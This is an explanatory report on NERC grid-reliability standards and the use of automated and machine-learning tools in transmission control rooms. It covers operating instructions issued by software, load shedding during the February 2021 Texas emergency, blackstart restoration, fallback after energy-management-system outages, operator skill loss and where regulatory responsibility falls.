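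On a worse phone line, the transmission operator says only, "Raise Unit 2 by fifty," and the plant operator hears "fifteen". The plant operator replies, "Unit 2, up fifteen." The transmission operator says, "No, that's wrong. Raise Unit 2 by five-zero megawatts, to 250." The plant operator repeats "five-zero, to 250" and the transmission operator confirms it. Without the repetition, the unit would have stopped at 215 MW and imports at 1,215 MW. The transmission operator would have found out only after the unit had finished ramping, when perhaps a third of the 30 minutes was gone.

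Repeating an order in different words can catch errors that a verbatim repetition misses. Suppose a grid operator wants to relieve an overload by raising Unit 2's output, and the screen shows the unit at 200 megawatts when it is really at 270. The order "take Unit 2 to 250" sounds right when the plant repeats it exactly. If the plant operator instead answers "bringing Unit 2 down to 250," the grid operator can tell that the order would lower the unit's output and make the overload worse.

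Repeating an order back protects against mishearing, slips of the tongue and some misunderstandings. It does not help if both people agree on a bad order, or if the receiver carries out a good one badly. In 2011 the technician at North Gila read his switching order back step by step and then skipped a step. NERC's *Project 2007-02, COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification* cites two studies of utility errors, one covering nearly 400 switching mishaps and the other dispatchers at 18 utilities. The studies attributed 19% and 18% of errors to communication, so about four in five had some other main cause.

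### When software gives the order

NERC wrote these rules for two people talking, and software can now take over the issuer's part to varying degrees.

| What happens | Operating Instruction? | Who issued it | Must the recipient obey? | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EMS sends a set-point to a plant's controller | No, according to the drafting team | No person; the company's system sent it | Not under TOP-001 or IRO-001, though a contract or market rule may require it | The signal and the plant's response |
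| An operator reads out a tool's draft | Yes | The operator | Yes, subject to the exceptions | An ordinary recording, with no sign of the tool |
| A synthetic voice delivers an order that an operator approved | Arguably | The operator | Probably | A recording, and the approval if the company logs it |
| A synthetic voice gives an order that nobody approved | No | Nobody with authority to do so | No | A recording that may sound like any other |
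| A tool opens the company's own breaker | No, it is the company's "own action" | Not applicable | There is no recipient | SCADA and tool logs |

**Dispatch signals.** The drafting team wrote in its rationale that the definition of Operating Instruction is "not intended to include electronic (system to system) instruction". That sentence is not in the Glossary, and NERC did not repeat it when explaining the definition to FERC in its petition. But the definition's phrase "by operating personnel" also suggests that electronic signals are excluded. Including them would be impractical, because a plant that receives a new set-point every four seconds gets 21,600 a day, and each one it failed to follow could be a violation of R5. Plants follow these signals for other reasons. The ISO/RTO Council, which represents regional grid operators, told FERC that its members' market rules or tariffs require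 strict adherence to their commands.

Set-points sent from one system to another are not Operating Instructions, even when a learned tool calculates them. A closed-loop tool could therefore move dozens of plants without issuing an Operating Instruction, and the rules on training, confirmation and refusal would not apply to its signals. NERC does, however, give a text message as an example of a written Operating Instruction. If an operator types "Unit 2 to 250" to the plant's control room, a person reads it and must comply. If the operator instead types 250 into an EMS field that feeds the plant's controller, it is probably a system-to-system signal, although the decision is the same.

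A tool's recommendation is only a discussion of options, even if it is worded as a command, until an operator gives it to the plant as an order. It then becomes an Operating Instruction. The plant has the same duty to obey it as any other order, and no way of knowing that software wrote it.

Software-drafted orders could be better worded, since a program can always use the company's equipment names and time format. But they weaken the check on the plant operator's answer, because an operator reading a script may compare the answer only with the script and not with what they meant to order. If the draft names Unit 3 instead of Unit 2, the plant operator repeats "Unit 3" and the operator confirms it because the words match. The company could have the operator say what the order should achieve, for example "this should bring imports under 1,200", so that the plant operator can object that Unit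 3 is out of service. It should also log the draft next to the recording.

If a program phones the plant and speaks an order that no operator decided on, the order is not an Operating Instruction, so the plant has no duty under TOP-001 to follow it. The company remains responsible for what the program does. FERC accepted in 2015 that when a Transmission Operator delegates tasks to another company, the registered entity still answers for violations, and it would be surprising if delegating to software reduced that responsibility. NERC's *Standard IRO-001-2* (2011) required certified personnel to carry out any task a Reliability Coordinator delegated, but the current version has dropped that provision.

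If an operator approved the words and the program only spoke them, the order is much more like a text message, and the company could fairly call it the operator's command. But the three-part rule covers orders that are oral and "person-to-person". A company could argue that a program's call is not person-to-person and so needs no repetition, even in an Emergency. The least familiar kind of order would then have the weakest check. The operator who approved the order should stay on the line to hear the answer.

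The plant operator's position is worse, because they may not know whether a control room operator approved the call, or even whether it came from the control room. Ignoring a genuine order from a Reliability Coordinator is a Severe violation, but following a fake one changes the plant's output for no reason. The sensible response is to call the control room back on a known number. Some utilities already have a rule that would help. SnoPUD's *Communications*, part of the Washington State utility's switching rules, requires people who give or take switching orders to identify themselves and make sure they know whom they are talking to.

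A tool that opens one of the company's own breakers through SCADA gives no one an order, so COM-002-4 does not apply. If the breaker had no remote control, the tool would have to ask a field worker to open it. SnoPUD's rules would forbid this, because they require the System Operator to give switching communications directly to the employee at the switch. The standards therefore restrict a tool less when it opens a breaker itself than when it asks a trained worker to do it. This is somewhat odd, because the worker might notice a mistake.

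Software could also receive the order. If a control room operator orders a plant to raise output and a voice program answers, a person has still issued the command, so the plant must comply. But hearing the order repeated back confirms very little, because a program can repeat a sentence perfectly when nobody at the plant has heard it. The operator could ask for information that isn't in the order, such as the unit's present output and when it will reach the new level, though a program connected to the plant's controls could answer that too. A plant that could be reached only through such a program might also breach COM-001, which requires Generator Operators to maintain "Interpersonal Communication" with the control room. NERC defines that term as a medium that lets "two or more individuals" interact.

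## Handling emergencies and restoring the system

The most drastic order an operator can give is to disconnect customers. NERC's EOP-011 covers the steps leading up to that order, and EOP-005 and EOP-006 cover rebuilding the network after a blackout. All three require detailed preparation but leave most decisions during the emergency to the people on shift.

### Plans and alerts

Each Transmission Operator and Balancing Authority must write Operating Plans for emergencies and have its Reliability Coordinator review them. The Transmission Operator's plan covers measures such as recalling lines from maintenance, rerouting power and shedding load (deliberately disconnecting customers). The Balancing Authority's plan covers generation shortages. The current standard, NERC's *EOP-011-4* (2026), also requires the Balancing Authority's plan to keep critical natural gas facilities out of demand-reduction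 programs during extreme cold. The Balancing Authority decides which facilities count as critical.

If generation runs short, the Reliability Coordinator declares an Energy Emergency Alert (EEA), either on its own or at a Balancing Authority's request. It may start at whichever level conditions require. In Texas, ERCOT went through all three levels on the night of 15 February 2021. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), ERCOT's triggers for each level at the time depended mainly on its reserves, the extra capacity that could respond quickly if a generator failed.

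| Level | Meaning | ERCOT's trigger in 2021 | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | All available generation is committed, and reserves are at risk | Reserves below 2,300 megawatts | 00:15 |
| EEA 2 | The Balancing Authority can't meet expected demand without measures such as paid demand reductions | Reserves below 1,750 megawatts, or frequency stuck below 59.91 hertz | 01:07 |
| EEA 3 | Disconnecting customers is imminent or under way | Reserves below 1,430 megawatts | 01:20 |

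These thresholds are harder to automate than they look because, for the first two levels, ERCOT's operators also had to judge whether reserves would recover within 30 minutes. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid north of Texas, relied on a longer forecast and told its members on the Sunday morning that an EEA 1 would begin at 05:00 on Monday. About five hours then passed between SPP's first and third levels, compared with 65 minutes for ERCOT.

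A machine-learning tool could plausibly improve that forecast. But a false alert may prompt unnecessary appeals to the public and changes in neighbouring control rooms, and people may take the next alert less seriously.

### Who controls the load shedding

EOP-011 requires plans for "operator-controlled manual Load shedding" that operators can carry out quickly enough to deal with the emergency. The plans must also minimise overlap between the circuits reserved for manual shedding and those that relays disconnect automatically when frequency or voltage falls too low, because a relay cannot shed load that an operator has already disconnected.

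According to NERC (2014), the drafting team added "operator-controlled" in response to stakeholder comments. The phrase clearly covers an operator who accepts a tool's list of circuits and opens them. It arguably also covers an operator who orders 100 megawatts off and lets a program choose the circuits and rotate them every half hour, since the operator still decides the amount and can stop the program. It does not cover a closed-loop tool that decides by itself to cut 100 megawatts from the city. A company could add such a tool alongside its manual plan, but not replace the plan with it.

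The standard does not specify how much load to cut in a given situation, how to share the cut among neighbourhoods, or how long each neighbourhood should go without power.

### Texas, 15 February 2021

The Texas grid has only limited connections to its neighbours, so ERCOT could not import enough power to cover a large shortage. In the three hours from about 22:00 on 14 February, generators totalling roughly 6,000 megawatts failed or cut their output, mostly because equipment froze. ERCOT called on customers who had agreed to reduce demand. This was not enough, and at 01:20 it began ordering transmission companies to disconnect customers who had not agreed to be cut off.

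| Time | New order (megawatts) | Total ordered (megawatts) | Frequency at the time (hertz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.944 |
| 01:45 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 59.820 |
| 01:50 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 59.496 |
| 01:55 | 3,500 | 8,500 | 59.306 |
| 02:00 | 2,000 | 10,500 | Rising, and above 60 by 02:02 |

The first order worked for a few minutes, and frequency was back at 60 hertz by 01:26. Generators then began failing much faster. At 01:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer on protective relays at many power plants. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, over a quarter of what was running, and all of ERCOT might have lost power. The frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

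At 01:54 the frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 hertz. The first automatic block, 5% of the system's load, was set to disconnect at 59.3 hertz. A few relays tripped anyway because the frequency was so close to their setting, disconnecting about 276 megawatts of load.

The operators mainly had to decide how much load to cut each time. If they cut too little, the timer would run out, and if they cut too much, the frequency could rise too high and trip more generators. The orders needed several minutes to take full effect, so operators had to choose the next amount before seeing the result of the last. The frequency did overshoot slightly, to 60.094 hertz at 02:09, and by 02:30 ERCOT had ordered 1,500 megawatts of load restored.

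### The customers who lost power

ERCOT decided the total amount of power to cut, but the local transmission and distribution companies chose the circuits. Their plans protected hospitals, police stations and other critical customers, but not most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed, because nobody had identified those sites as critical. Cutting power to these sites reduced the gas supply to power plants, which made the shortage worse. The investigators could not establish by how much, since storm damage was cutting off gas sites at the same time.

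By that evening ERCOT had ordered 20,000 megawatts of load disconnected, and companies that had planned for much smaller cuts could not rotate the outages among customers. They were supposed to reserve at least 25% of load for the automatic relays. On a load of 70,000 megawatts, that leaves 52,500. If circuits with critical customers carried another 40% of the total, only 24,500 megawatts would remain, and disconnecting 20,000 would leave just 4,500 to rotate with. Some companies disconnected circuits reserved for the relays, which weakened the last defence against a collapse.

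More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, and most of the deaths were connected to the outages.

FERC has since approved EOP-011-4, which together with TOP-002-5 addresses three key recommendations from the Texas inquiry, according to NERC's *Statement on February FERC Open Meeting*. Companies must now plan how to identify critical gas sites. They may use the automatic circuits for manual shedding only when system conditions warrant it, which a person still has to judge.

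A decision in another control room also affected who lost power. At 04:17 that morning, MISO could have relieved its overloaded lines by cutting the imports it was carrying to SPP. Its operators held off because they knew that SPP and ERCOT were in trouble. PJM took some wind generation offline to relieve the lines, and MISO did not order cuts until 07:30. A tool trained only to keep MISO's own lines within limits would probably have recommended cutting the imports immediately.

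### Seconds and minutes

The argument for letting a tool act without approval is strongest for events that end before an operator can respond. According to POWER (2026), NERC has reported data centers and similar "computational loads" dropping off the grid or making power flows oscillate within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". On 10 July 2024, a series of faults on a 230-kilovolt line in the Eastern Interconnection led data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts almost at once. NERC also reviewed 26 such events in Texas and found that cryptocurrency mines' consumption could fall by 17% to 95% within milliseconds of an ordinary fault.

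On 4 May 2026 NERC issued its highest-level alert on these loads, with seven actions for companies on matters such as modelling, commissioning and protection. FERC has also ordered new standards for them. An advisory tool would not help in the first seconds of such an event because nobody could read its advice in time. Companies already use relays and other automatic controls at that speed, so the case for a learned controller depends on whether it would do better than a fixed rule that engineers can study in advance.

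Researchers have trained reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error in a simulator, to shed load after a fault. The programs can learn to bring voltage back to normal in simulations of the IEEE 39-bus system, a common test case with ten generators. These tests are still far from an emergency like the one in February 2021, when 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central states failed, cut output or could not start.

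The Texas emergency was slower. ERCOT's operators gave four orders in the 15 minutes from 01:45, about one every five minutes, which left time for a person to read a recommendation and act on it. An advisory tool that suggests how much load to cut would suit an emergency at that pace.

Such a tool probably would not have calculated the right amount. Before 01:00 Texas was losing generation at about 2,000 megawatts an hour, so a tool that extended the trend would have estimated that the first order of 1,000 megawatts was enough for half an hour. But between 01:35 and 01:49 Texas lost more than 3,200 megawatts, about seven times the earlier rate.

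Records of past storms would not have helped much either. FERC and NERC counted four cold-weather events in ten years that put the grid at risk, and the unplanned outages that escalated in 2021 were over four times as large as those in the worst of the earlier three. A utility could add simulated storms, but engineers would have to guess how plants fail in them, and the plants' own design temperatures were a poor guide. About 81% of the outages, output cuts and failed starts happened above the unit's design temperature, when it should have been able to run.

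ERCOT's live data was also unreliable. ERCOT later found that some of the companies representing generators had not promptly updated the reserves they reported. A tool using those figures would have worked from the wrong reserves, as ERCOT's operators did, though it might have caught the error by comparing reported reserves with how far the frequency fell each time a generator tripped. At 01:18, for example, the loss of just 133 megawatts lowered the frequency by 0.031 hertz. A simple program would have suited this check, with or without machine learning.

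### Choosing the customers by formula

A tool that picks which circuits to disconnect can cause harm even if it applies its selection rule perfectly. Suppose the city utility has to cut 10 megawatts and can disconnect either of two feeders that each carry that much. Feeder A serves 3,000 homes, and feeder B serves 40 customers, including a gas compressor that supplies a 150-megawatt power plant. A program that minimises the number of customers disconnected will choose B. If the plant then shuts down, the operator has to disconnect 15 more feeders like A, with 45,000 homes, to make up for the lost output.

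The utility can fix this if it knows about the compressor. It is harder to decide whether a home that has been dark for six hours should count for more than one that has been dark for one, or whether to spare an area with many elderly residents at the expense of one with many shops. Utilities already make these choices, often without stating them, when they put their circuits in order. A program would at least require someone to write the weights down. That is best done before winter, by people who can answer to the public for them, because an operator with a nine-minute timer running cannot review the ethics of a list. During the emergency, the operator can check only whether the list contains a circuit they know should stay on and whether the same neighbourhood has been off too long.

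### Restarting a dead network

NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* requires each Transmission Operator to have a restoration plan approved by its Reliability Coordinator. The plan is for when part of the grid has shut down and cannot be restored by reconnecting it to a neighbouring area that still has power. Most power plants need electricity to start, so restoration begins with a Blackstart Resource, a generator that can start without support from the grid.

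Suppose the city utility has a 40-megawatt hydro unit with blackstart capability. Operators start it, then close breakers one by one along a cranking path, the route that carries its power to a 300-megawatt gas plant. The gas plant uses this power to run the pumps and fans it needs to start. Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, because generators need some load to run steadily but a large block would drag the frequency down. This creates an island, a small grid running by itself, which operators later connect to other islands.

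| Step | What the plan must contain | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Start the first generator | Each Blackstart Resource's location, type and capacity | What to do if one fails to start |
| Energise the cranking path | The path and its initial switching | How to get around damaged equipment |
| Reconnect load | Voltage and frequency limits, and processes for restoring the loads needed for stability | The size and timing of each block |
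| Join islands | Processes for reconnecting areas, under the Reliability Coordinator's direction where a neighbour is involved | When to close the breaker |
| Return control to the Balancing Authority | A process that follows the Reliability Coordinator's criteria | Whether the system is ready |

The plan must also describe how the utility will meet its agreements to supply nuclear plants with off-site power, including the priority for restoring it. The blackstart phase ends when operators no longer have to choose the next load to reconnect based on the need to control frequency or voltage.

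Before joining two islands, operators have to bring the islands' frequencies, voltages and phase angles close together, or closing the breaker could damage generators and black out both islands. Relays commonly keep the breaker from closing if these values differ too much. The relays do not test whether either island could survive a fault in the other, so an operator may reasonably wait until both have more generation running.

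NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* requires the Reliability Coordinator to have its own restoration plan. In NERC's 2016 draft of *EOP-006-3*, the plan includes a high-level strategy for restoring the Interconnection, and criteria and conditions for re-establishing interconnections. Each utility must coordinate its own strategies with the high-level one.

### When the network differs from the plan

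A Transmission Operator must review its restoration plan every year. At least every five years, it must also verify by simulation, testing or analysis of real events that the plan works. If an unplanned permanent change to the network affects the plan, the operator has 90 days to submit a revision. The plan may therefore be out of date when a blackout happens, and storm damage may have changed the network further.

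EOP-005-3 has no clause that expressly lets operators depart from the restoration plan. The previous version told them to use their restoration strategies if they could not carry out the plan as expected. The current version requires the plan to include "strategies" and requires the utility to implement the plan. A utility that has an approved plan but fails to implement the relevant parts commits a Severe violation. An auditor would probably not penalise an operator for going around a fallen tower, but a careful utility would write alternative paths into the plan and give the shift supervisor authority to choose others.

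A tool that searches for a new cranking path would be useful during restoration, and operators could check its proposal with a power-flow calculation. But the tool needs data on which breakers are open and which lines are intact. The batteries that run a substation's meters and controls typically last only hours, so this data may get worse while operators are rebuilding the network.

Machine-learning tools have a better chance of predicting how much power customers will draw when their service is restored. After a long outage in cold weather, nearly every heater starts at once, so a feeder that normally takes 10 megawatts might take 20. If the plan limits each block of load to 5% of running capacity, an island with 340 megawatts running can accept 17, and that feeder would be too large. Utilities often reconnect feeders after ordinary storms, so there are many real examples to train on, although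 few involve a whole city that has been cold for two days.

System-wide restorations are so rare that an operator may never work through one. EOP-005 requires restoration training for operators every year, and at least two hours of it every two calendar years for field staff who would perform unusual switching tasks. Under EOP-006, the Reliability Coordinator must run two drills, exercises or simulations a year, and a Transmission Operator must take part when asked.

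The drills are also the best test of a restoration tool, provided the instructor does not reuse the simulations on which the supplier trained it. Otherwise the drill and the tool may share a wrong assumption, such as that gas keeps flowing during a blackout. RTO Insider's *EOP-005* describes a report by FERC, NERC and Texas RE on the risk that gas disruptions pose to blackstart plans. An instructor could tell the operators halfway through a drill that the gas plant has no fuel, leave the tool's data unchanged, and see whether they still follow the path the tool proposes to that plant.

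## Operating when the control-room software fails

Operators can lose their view of the network when nothing is wrong with the network. North American companies reported 42 such events involving the energy management system (EMS) in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, according to NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025). None caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. Under the test reproduced in ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* (2026), an event counts only if a control center loses monitoring or control in a way that degrades its ability to make necessary real-time decisions "for 30 continuous minutes or more".

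### How often, how long and why

In 27 of the events in 2024, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid. Another ten involved state estimation or contingency analysis, up from six in 2023, mostly because of problems in how companies modelled neighbouring networks. The 2011 blackout showed that companies needed to extend their models beyond their own borders. Many have done so, but their models now take in more inaccurate readings and faulty network layouts.

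The average event from 2020 to 2024 lasted 77 minutes, and NERC calculated EMS availability at 99.992%. Spread evenly, that is about 42 minutes of outage a year for each system, or one average event every 22 months. The true number of losses is probably higher and their typical length shorter, because reporting is voluntary and the count excludes events under 30 minutes. A few last much longer, such as a 2023 case in NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* in which a break interrupted SCADA communications for 11 and a half hours.

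Software was the largest cause of energy management system (EMS) events, followed by communications and maintenance. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* cites 521 EMS events between October 2013 and April 2019, or about 93 a year. The total for 2020 to 2024 was 231, about 46 a year, although the two counts may not use the same criteria.

Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* reports that Transmission Operators in its region lost SCADA or EMS five times in 2025, for about 79 minutes on average. ERCOT's state estimator found a solution more than 99.98% of the time, even though the readings most important to it were available only 92.4% of the time. A machine-learning tool that cannot tolerate missing readings would be unavailable far more often than the estimator.

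NERC released its 2026 report on 24 June. The summary from the American Public Power Association (2026), which represents publicly owned utilities, covers generator failures, data centers and batteries but not the EMS.

### When the link between control centers breaks

Some companies run the EMS at one control center while their operators work at another. If the link between the two centers fails, the software keeps running but the operators cannot see it or send commands through it. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) summarizes three cases.

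- Maintenance on a backup power supply knocked out a firewall. The encrypted tunnel between the centers was active, but an addressing fault stopped data from passing through it.
- A tunnel failed for an unknown reason, and two communication servers each took over as the primary. Their databases no longer matched, and the EMS had to start again from cold.
- A private Ethernet line between the centers degraded.

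In the first case, checking that the tunnel was up would not have revealed the problem. NERC also found that an expired licence for the tunnel software could cut the link. In another event, a company replaced a failed GPS clock, configured the network time incorrectly, and lost all monitoring and control.

R20 of TOP-001-6 requires a Transmission Operator to have redundant, separately routed equipment for exchanging data with its Reliability Coordinator and others. R21 requires it to test that redundancy at least every 90 days and, if the test fails, to start restoring it within two hours. But R20 covers equipment "within" the primary control center, so it does not clearly apply to a link between a company's own two centers. A cyber-security standard, CIP-012-2, now fills part of this gap. According to an ERCOT notice (2026), it took effect on 1 July 2026 and requires protection against losing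 assessment and monitoring data in transit between control centers.

Backup equipment can also cause the failure. In a 2023 case, an incomplete switch from one firewall to another left a company without monitoring. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a new lesson on a SCADA failover and another on telecommunications lost through poor oversight of a contractor. A machine-learning tool that runs on its supplier's servers adds another link, licence and contractor for the control room to depend on.

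### The fallback, in order

Suppose the city utility's contingency analysis last solved at 14:00 and fails at 14:10. R9 of TOP-001-6 requires the utility to notify its Reliability Coordinator once the outage has lasted 30 minutes, at 14:40. But the next Real-time Assessment is due by 14:30, so an operator who waits until notice is required will already have missed it.

The operator should first confirm the failure by checking the time of the last valid solution and whether measurements are still changing. The next step is to call at once and ask the coordinator to perform the assessment for the utility and log it every 30 minutes. What the operator does after that depends on which tools still work. NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017) describes four abnormal situations.

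| What still works | How to follow present conditions | How to assess the next failure | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data; analysis not solving | SCADA and alarms | Coordinator's tools, or an offline study on current data | Log of the tool failure; the coordinator's assessment log or saved studies |
| Some data; analysis solving | Alarms, with the state estimator filling gaps and staff phoning in missing values | The utility's own contingency analysis | Run logs and call recordings |
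| Some data; analysis not solving | Alarms where data arrives, and phone calls | Coordinator's tools, or an offline study with values entered by hand | Saved studies and call recordings |
| No data and no analysis | Neighbours, staff at substations, and separate phase-angle sensors | Coordinator's tools, or an offline study updated by hand | Phone logs, the coordinator's log and the procedure for losing the EMS |

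The coordinator can help only if its own data is good. If its readings come through the utility's EMS, the failure may have left both control rooms without current data. A utility should find out beforehand which of its readings reach the coordinator without passing through the EMS.

The guidance also lets a company reuse its previous results if conditions have not changed significantly. The company must have defined "no significant system changes" and how long it may rely on old results. The city utility might allow one hour, provided that no major line or generator has changed status and imports have moved by less than 50 megawatts. This works when only the analysis has failed, because without SCADA data the operator cannot directly tell whether conditions have changed.

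NERC calls staff who read meters at substations "human RTUs", after the remote terminal units that normally send the readings. If each call to them takes a minute, collecting readings from 20 substations takes 20 minutes, and the first reading is nearly 20 minutes old by the end. The operator also cannot run an offline study while making the calls, so a desk with one person at night needs a list of people to call in.

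If the primary control center cannot recover, operators move to the backup. Under EOP-008, the company's plan must get the backup fully working within two hours and include actions to manage the risk during the move. Operators must still complete an assessment every 30 minutes, so up to four fall due while some of them may be on the road. The guidance cites the standard's previous version, EOP-008-1. NERC petitioned FERC for EOP-008-2 in March 2017, and the DTECH conference session *Loss of Energy Management System* (2025) named it as the applicable rule.

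The backup can also fail. *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), from the North American Transmission Forum, an industry group, considers how utilities would operate after losing both control systems, and calls its answer a "spare tire". FERC and NERC also studied how losing SCADA or the EMS would affect restoration after a blackout, according to BIC Magazine's *FERC, NERC issue report on grid restoration absent SCADA, EMS*.

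### Does losing a learned tool count as an outage?

R9 covers outages of "telemetering and control equipment, monitoring and assessment capabilities" and the associated communication channels. It does not list programs, so whether it covers a given machine-learning tool is a matter of judgment. The event category is a separate question and depends on whether operators can still make the decisions they need to.

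| Tool that fails for 30 minutes | Notice under R9? | Reportable event? |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate that has replaced or screens the contingency analysis | Yes | Probably, unless the conventional analysis can take over |
| Surrogate that runs between conventional analyses | Arguably not | Probably not |
| Alarm ranker, with the full alarm list still available | Arguable | Only if operators cannot cope with the full list |
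| Closed-loop voltage controller | Probably, as control equipment | Only if operators cannot control voltage another way |
| Switching adviser | Probably not | Only if operators cannot choose the switching themselves |

A utility that keeps its older methods in working order therefore has fewer outages to report. The entries in the last column can also change over time. Losing the switching adviser in its first month would not degrade operators' decisions, because they were relieving overloads without it a month earlier, but losing it eight years later might.

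The outage-notification wording does not clearly cover a tool that is running but wrong. Operators who notice the fault may have to notify the coordinator if they switch the tool off, but not if they leave it on. A utility should therefore tell its coordinator about a serious known fault whether or not it switches the tool off.

### Can operators still do it by hand?

Endsley and Kiris measured how people made decisions just after an automated system failed. Skill loss over months or years is harder to study, and the better evidence on it comes from other professions.

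Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising an instrument failure. Grid operators do similar mental work when they operate without the EMS.

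In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using an AI tool to spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such a growth about 28% of the time before the centers adopted the tool and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

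Neither study shows how quickly a grid operator would lose the ability to relieve an overload unaided. Even if nobody forgets anything, staff turnover will bring in operators who may never have done the job without the adviser. If 8% of a control room's operators leave and are replaced each year, nearly half will have joined since the adviser arrived after eight years. Operators already need simulation hours to renew their certificates, and a utility could run some of those hours with the adviser switched off.

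### When a closed-loop tool hands back control

The closest real case among NERC's lessons involved conventional automatic generation control. In 2023, after a scheduled quarterly model update, the program sent invalid set-points to a company's power plants because of an error in translating the model. The company's area control error, which measures how far the company is from balancing its own area, moved outside its expected range. The program kept running, so the failure did not return control to a person. Operators need a quick way to suspend a closed-loop tool as well as a plan for when it suspends itself.

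Suppose the city utility has a closed-loop tool that holds voltage up by switching eight capacitor banks. On a hot afternoon a line trips, and the tool keeps voltage near normal by switching in one bank after another. At 17:04 conditions fall outside the tool's training data, and it hands control to the operator. Voltage is at 96.2% of normal, the lower limit is 95%, and one bank is still unused. Rising demand is lowering the voltage by 0.2 percentage points a minute, and each bank adds about one point.

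The operator has six minutes before voltage reaches the limit, and using the last bank adds another five. The nearest spare generator takes ten minutes to start, so the operator has about one minute after the handover to order it started.

In the first five minutes the operator needs to know:

- which equipment the tool was controlling, and whether that equipment is now holding its last setting or following a simpler automatic rule
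- which commands the tool sent in the last few minutes, and whether any are still in progress
- which limits the system has passed or is approaching, and how much time remains
- how much of the reserve the tool has used
- why it stopped, and whether the same bad data is reaching other screens

The reserve is the most urgent item here, and it is easy to miss because the tool kept the voltage looking normal while it used up the banks. If the tool had handed over with three banks left, the operator would have had 21 minutes instead of 11. The utility could therefore require the tool to alert the operator when it has used half of its banks, even if its confidence is still high. The display should show the time remaining in minutes so that operators don't have to calculate it during a disturbance.

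If the limit is an IROL, a handover from the tool to a human operator does not restart the Tv period. Suppose imports passed the limit at 16:50 with a Tv of 30 minutes, and the tool fails at 17:04. The operator has 16 minutes left, because R12 applies to the Transmission Operator, regardless of whether a person or a tool was in control.

### Running a shift without the tool

A utility can find out how much its operators depend on the switching adviser by having them work a shift without it. The adviser should keep running out of their sight so that engineers can later compare its advice with what the operators did. A second certified operator should watch the adviser and be able to step in. The utility should choose a day when the network is well within its limits, and use the simulator for storms and multiple failures.

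The organization should run the same test before it installs the adviser. Suppose operators take 12 minutes on average to relieve an overload in that first test, and three years later they take 7 minutes with the adviser and 19 without it. The later figures alone show a 12-minute gap, but not whether the adviser was good or the operators had got worse. The first test shows that operators are 7 minutes slower unaided than before.

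The average also hides the slowest cases, which matter most. If relief times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, operators averaging 12 minutes would take more than 30 minutes about once in 740 overloads, and operators averaging 19 minutes would do so about once in 30 overloads. Very slow times are probably more common than in a bell curve, so engineers should also look at the slowest results individually.

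If operators cannot meet their deadlines without the adviser, the utility can schedule more practice without it or add a person to the shift. Otherwise the utility has to treat the adviser as essential equipment, keep a tested backup, and call the Reliability Coordinator whenever the adviser fails.

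## Answering for a decision that followed a vendor's tool

If an operator follows a supplier's bad advice and the network exceeds a limit, the utility, rather than the operator or the supplier, answers to NERC. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act allows penalties against a "user or owner or operator of the bulk-power system", and NERC applies this to the organisations on its register. In that phrase, "operator" means a company that runs part of the grid, not the employee at the desk. A company that only sells software to the utility is not a user, owner or operator.

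A contract can't change this. Suppose the city utility's supplier agrees in writing to take over all responsibility for TOP-001 compliance. If the tool then causes a violation, the utility may be able to sue the supplier for breach, but NERC is not a party to the contract and will still pursue the utility. FERC has taken the same position on Transmission Operators that delegate tasks to other companies. Even CIP-013, NERC's cyber-security standard on supplier risks, puts its duties on the companies that buy the products.

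### Sharing responsibility with another company

Registered entities can share their compliance duties in two ways. In a joint registration, one organisation takes on a function's duties for others, as a power agency might for its member cities. In a coordinated registration, two or more entities agree in writing who answers for which requirements of a function they all perform.

CAISO and Southern California Edison, the utility that owned the San Onofre protection scheme, have divided the Transmission Operator's duties under a September 2008 agreement, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014), which settled the case against Imperial Irrigation District over the 2011 blackout. In FERC's order on CAISO, which has the same title and year, FERC and NERC found that CAISO had violated the standards by not monitoring the current on Path 44 against the scheme's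 trigger. Edison reached a separate settlement, so both companies were investigated even though they had divided the function.

A supplier could share in this way only by registering with NERC. That is possible in principle, because companies that run power plants for their owners already register as Generator Operators. A supplier that ran a closed-loop voltage tool from its own control room, with its own staff able to override it, might plausibly register for part of the Transmission Operator function. Few software companies are likely to do so, because they would then need certified operators, face audits and risk the same penalties as a utility.

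### From a violation to a penalty

A case usually starts when auditors find a problem or the company reports itself. The Regional Entity decides whether the company violated a requirement, for how long, and how much risk the violation posed to the grid. The risk factor and severity level guide the size of any penalty, but the Regional Entity also considers the circumstances. It can therefore find that violating a requirement with a High risk factor posed little risk. The company must also correct the problem and take steps to prevent a repeat, which NERC calls mitigation.

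Many cases end there. RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)* mentions two programs for lower-risk cases, called Find, Fix, Track and Report and Compliance Exceptions. In a more serious case, the Regional Entity proposes a penalty, which the company can settle or contest. NERC then files a notice with FERC, and the penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it.

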